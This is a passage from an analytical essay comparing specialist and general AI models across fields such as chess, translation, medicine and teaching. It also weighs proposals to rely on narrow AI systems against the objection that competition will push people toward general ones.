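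Leaving out unfinished leads cuts the estimate of how long leads last by more than half. Suppose half of all specialists lose their lead after six months and the other half after ten years. In 2026, every finished lead among specialists released since 2023 will have lasted six months, because the ten-year leads are still going. People are also more likely to remember BloombergGPT, whose defeat made a good story, than a chess engine that stayed ahead for another year. The record may also be biased in the other direction, because developers may never publish a specialist that is already behind when they finish it.

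The choice of dates matters less. If a lag ended only when someone published a score, BloombergGPT's would be about two months instead of −0.5, and both medians would stay the same. If Med-PaLM 2's lag also ended at GPT-4's release, the median of the finished cases would fall from 6 months to 5.

The small sample is a much bigger problem. If the ten cases were a random sample of all specialists, the true median would lie between the second and ninth values with a probability of

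1 − 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 98%.

The second value is 0 months and the ninth is at least 31 months, with no known upper limit, so the typical lead could be nonexistent or last for years. The sample also isn't random, because it contains only specialists that someone compared with a general model, and because GPT-4 ended three of the leads and OpenAI reasoning models ended two others.

These cases don't show that leads are getting shorter. The two longest finished lags do belong to the two oldest specialists that general models have overtaken. But SAM and NYUTron date from the same few months as BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2, and no published comparison shows that SAM's or NYUTron's lead has ended.

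Specialist leads that rest on public text are vulnerable because general models keep getting more of the same text. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) gives the example of ConfliBERT, a model for texts about political conflict. When it appeared, the best broadly trained model of its kind was BERT, trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. A successor, ModernBERT, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, including a lot of news and analysis about conflict. The paper advises political scientists to fine-tune the newest broad model instead of building a new specialist every few years, though it expects some fields will still need their own specialist models.

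Specialist models can improve too. In Han and colleagues' test of scientific evidence, the newest science model, Intern-S2 Preview, beat several mid-tier general models and trailed general models by less than earlier science models had. It still scored eight points below the average general model.

### Education-tuned models

Teaching is a recent case without exact dates. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and two versions of InnoSpark, which its developers made by training a large general model further for education. The basic teaching test has 45 scenarios, such as planning a lesson or tutoring a simulated student over several turns. The test of educational judgment has 1,000 items. Half require the best response to a classroom situation, and the rest require material such as feedback on a student's work. The table gives scores out of 100 for both InnoSpark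 models and four of the general ones.

| Model | General ability | Safety | Basic teaching | Educational judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.4 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 94.4 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2 | 89.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 74.2 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 65.9 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 68.0 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 65.2 |

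The InnoSpark models came sixth and seventh of nine in basic teaching and last in educational judgment. Jiang and colleagues say general models matched or passed InnoSpark's education scores within months of its release, through ordinary version updates. They give no dates or earlier scores, so the lag can't be calculated. Several of them appear to have worked on InnoSpark too, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

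The test left out the general model from which InnoSpark was made, so it doesn't show that education training was useless. InnoSpark may have improved on that model and still fallen behind newer ones. The basic teaching scores also rest on only 45 scenarios. The judgment test may be flawed too, because all the models chose the same "wrong" option on many items, and there is no agreed standard for the right response.

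Jiang and colleagues suggest that specialization lasts longest where answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics and code but not in education. Code is a poor example, because automatic checks helped general models just as much as specialized ones.

Specialization did give InnoSpark an advantage in control. Safe-InnoSpark refused 99.7% of the requests that the test's designers thought it should refuse, while the three American models refused between 39.5% and 50.4%. Some of those requests were objectionable only by Chinese norms, so a school elsewhere might not want the same behavior. A school that wants this behavior could have reason to choose the specialist even though it teaches slightly worse.

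### Proposals to rely on narrow systems

Some researchers and campaigners want society to rely on limited AI systems instead of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Their proposals differ in what they would limit.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from AGI. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some would coordinate other services, and some would develop new ones when people asked for them. Developers would test each service before releasing it, and it would not modify itself afterward.

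Each of Drexler's services performs a narrow task but may draw on broad knowledge. A translator, for example, only turns one text into another, but he expects it to improve with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. A frontier language model that only translates could therefore be one of his services. Four years after the report, he revisited it in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and found that its general picture still fit well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected.

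Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he recommends building "Tool AI" instead. He considers AI most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. He accepts AlphaGo because it is capable but narrow, and a small language model because it is general but weak. He also accepts general systems at human level, with more careful management. He claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" without AGI, but concedes that cures for diseases would take longer.

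*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a plan in three phases. The first would use national laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second would make the arrangement international, and the third would develop powerful AI that people can control. One condition of the plan would keep AI systems from becoming superhuman at general tasks. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), has since repeated the call for an international ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

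None of these proposals would require people to give up every general model in use today. How much people would lose depends on how much generality the proposals rule out and how good the alternatives are in each field.

### The competitiveness objection

Critics doubt that such a restriction could last. Applied to narrow systems, their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In many valuable kinds of work, general systems do better than narrow ones or cost less, or soon will.
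2. A company or country that uses the better system gains an advantage over those that don't.
3. Competitors will not give up such an advantage for long, even if using the system is risky.
4. Therefore, a strategy that relies on narrow systems will break down.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is a common source for this objection. It argues that AI agents, which act on their own, will displace tools, which only advise people. One reason is that waiting for a person slows a tool down. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to study and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also give advice, so in principle it can do anything a tool can.

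However, the essay is about autonomy rather than breadth. A narrow trading program can act without supervision, and a general model can be limited to answering questions. The essay therefore supports the second and third premises but barely addresses the first.

A version of its last argument does apply to breadth. A general model that can call a specialist should be able to do whatever the specialist can, plus everything else, provided it knows when to call the specialist and passes on the answer correctly. But a business that already knows it needs a million invoices sorted gains nothing by having a general model call the sorter.

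Supporters of narrow systems can challenge the third premise by pointing out that laws affect what is competitive. A hospital, for example, can't gain an advantage from a medical device it isn't allowed to use. Even Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Keep The Future Human proposes a hard limit on the computation that goes into any neural network, arguing that governments can control computation much more easily than what software can do.

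Such a limit would barely affect some specialized systems. *Engineering the future* says that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took a hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a tenth of what the hospital model Lang1-1B used. The chapter also argues that a limit would encourage companies to build systems from several understandable parts, which now take more engineering work than one huge network. The limit would have to be enforced in every country with enough chips, because a country that ignored it would gain the advantage that the objection describes.

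Drexler questions whether the second premise applies to the most important decisions. He agrees that speed gives people a strong reason to hand tactical control to AI in markets and on battlefields. But strategic decisions are slower, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before they act on it, so he sees little to gain from giving up control. This reply only addresses AI autonomy, so a government could follow it and still take advice from a general model.

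Comparing general and specialized models can test only the first premise, which fails in some fields. Specialized models are far ahead in chess, and they led clearly at outlining objects when researchers last compared them. In other fields the gap is too small to matter to most users. A translator will hardly notice losing a fraction of a point in quality, but a small difference in reliability can ruin an agent's work over 20 steps. The premise is strongest for work that combines broad knowledge with reasoning, such as difficult medical cases. A competitor would also gain most from breaking the rules in this kind of work.

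### Specialists made from general models

The low price of a narrow system may be misleading if the system was derived from a general one, as Composer, ether0 and MedGemma were. *Engineering the future* cites the spread of distilled specialists as a sign that the industry is already moving toward smaller systems, but those specialists would not exist without the larger systems they were distilled from.

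*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* compares the internals of a general Llama model with those of a version tuned for medicine. It found that tuning mainly put more weight on the parts that respond to jargon, and did not reorganize the model's knowledge. The added weight was excessive and made the model overconfident about medical terms. If other specialists tuned from general models work the same way, most of their knowledge comes from the general model.

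*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) examines why it may be hard to avoid the general stage. Some skills may be learnable only after simpler ones, so a developer might need broad training data even to produce a narrow skill. The paper studies this with an artificial task in which harder problems combine easier ones. It also considers *pruning*, or cutting away the parts of a general network that a narrow task doesn't need. Pruning can't precisely keep the wanted skills and remove the rest, because skills are not neatly separated inside a network, but the paper tentatively finds that it produces better small, narrow systems than distillation or training from scratch.

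The paper goes too far in claiming that the most competent AI systems in any field are now general ones, since the best chess systems are still specialized. But the paper's experiments suggest that a ban on training general models would also make some narrow systems worse.

So the price depends on which step the rules forbid:

- **Using general models.** Developers could still train them privately and sell specialists made from them. Users would lose little in fields where those specialists are good, but society would still be building general models.
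- **Training larger general models.** Developers could keep making specialists from the ones that exist. *Engineering the future* quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of economic growth. That is an opinion and not a measurement, and an old base model can become a handicap, as Llama 2 did for the medical model built on it.
- **Training general models at all.** Specialists would have to start from their own field's data. By the transfer formula, fields with little data would pay the most.

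### The price in each field

The table compares the best general models with specialists built from general models and specialists built without them. The results come from different years and tests, so they are only a rough guide.

| Field | Specialist made from a general model | Specialist made without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Not needed | Far ahead of general models |
| Outlining objects in images | Not needed | Ahead in 2025, by 80.9 to 59.1 |
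| Hospital records in table form | Not needed | Ahead with plenty of labeled patients, behind or level with ten |
| Translation | About level with Gemini 3.1 Pro at WMT26 (Qwen-MT-Lumen) | Behind; NLLB ranked eighth at best at WMT25 |
| Programming | Level on one test in May 2026 and 13 points behind on another (Composer 2.5) | Probably far behind; AlphaCode was rated 1238 and o3 2724 |
| Medical exam questions | About four points behind in 2023 (Med-PaLM 2) | Far behind; BioMedLM scored about 50%, and the best general models now score over 99% |
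| Teaching | 7 points behind in basic teaching and 9 in judgment (InnoSpark-235B) | Unknown |

Going without general models would sacrifice no performance in the first two rows and little in the third, but it would sacrifice a lot in programming and medicine unless developers could still turn general models into specialists. AlphaCode and BioMedLM exaggerate that loss because both are old and small by today's standards. A model trained only on code with a current budget would do better than AlphaCode, though nobody knows by how much. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* asks for controllable tools in health, energy and education in place of superintelligence. Going by ELBench's results in the teaching row, a school that had to use a specialized tool would currently get slightly worse teaching.

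A comparison by field also leaves out work for which no specialist exists. Suppose a large company has 1,000 small tasks, such as checking one kind of form, and each comes up 10,000 times a year. A general model that costs $0.01 per query would do all of them for $100,000 a year. Building a specialist for each task at $2,000 would cost $2 million, and running them all would cost $5,000 a year. Each would need about 21 years to pay for itself, so the company would probably leave most of the tasks to people.

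Drexler would propose automating the development of new services. If automation cut the cost of a specialist from $2,000 to $100, the whole set would cost $105,000 in the first year, about the same as the general model, and much less after that. But a system that can turn a plain description of almost any office task into a working specialist would itself need very broad knowledge. Drexler thinks a collection of specialized development tools could supply that knowledge. If he is wrong, the cheapest way to produce narrow systems for every small task would be to build them with a general model.
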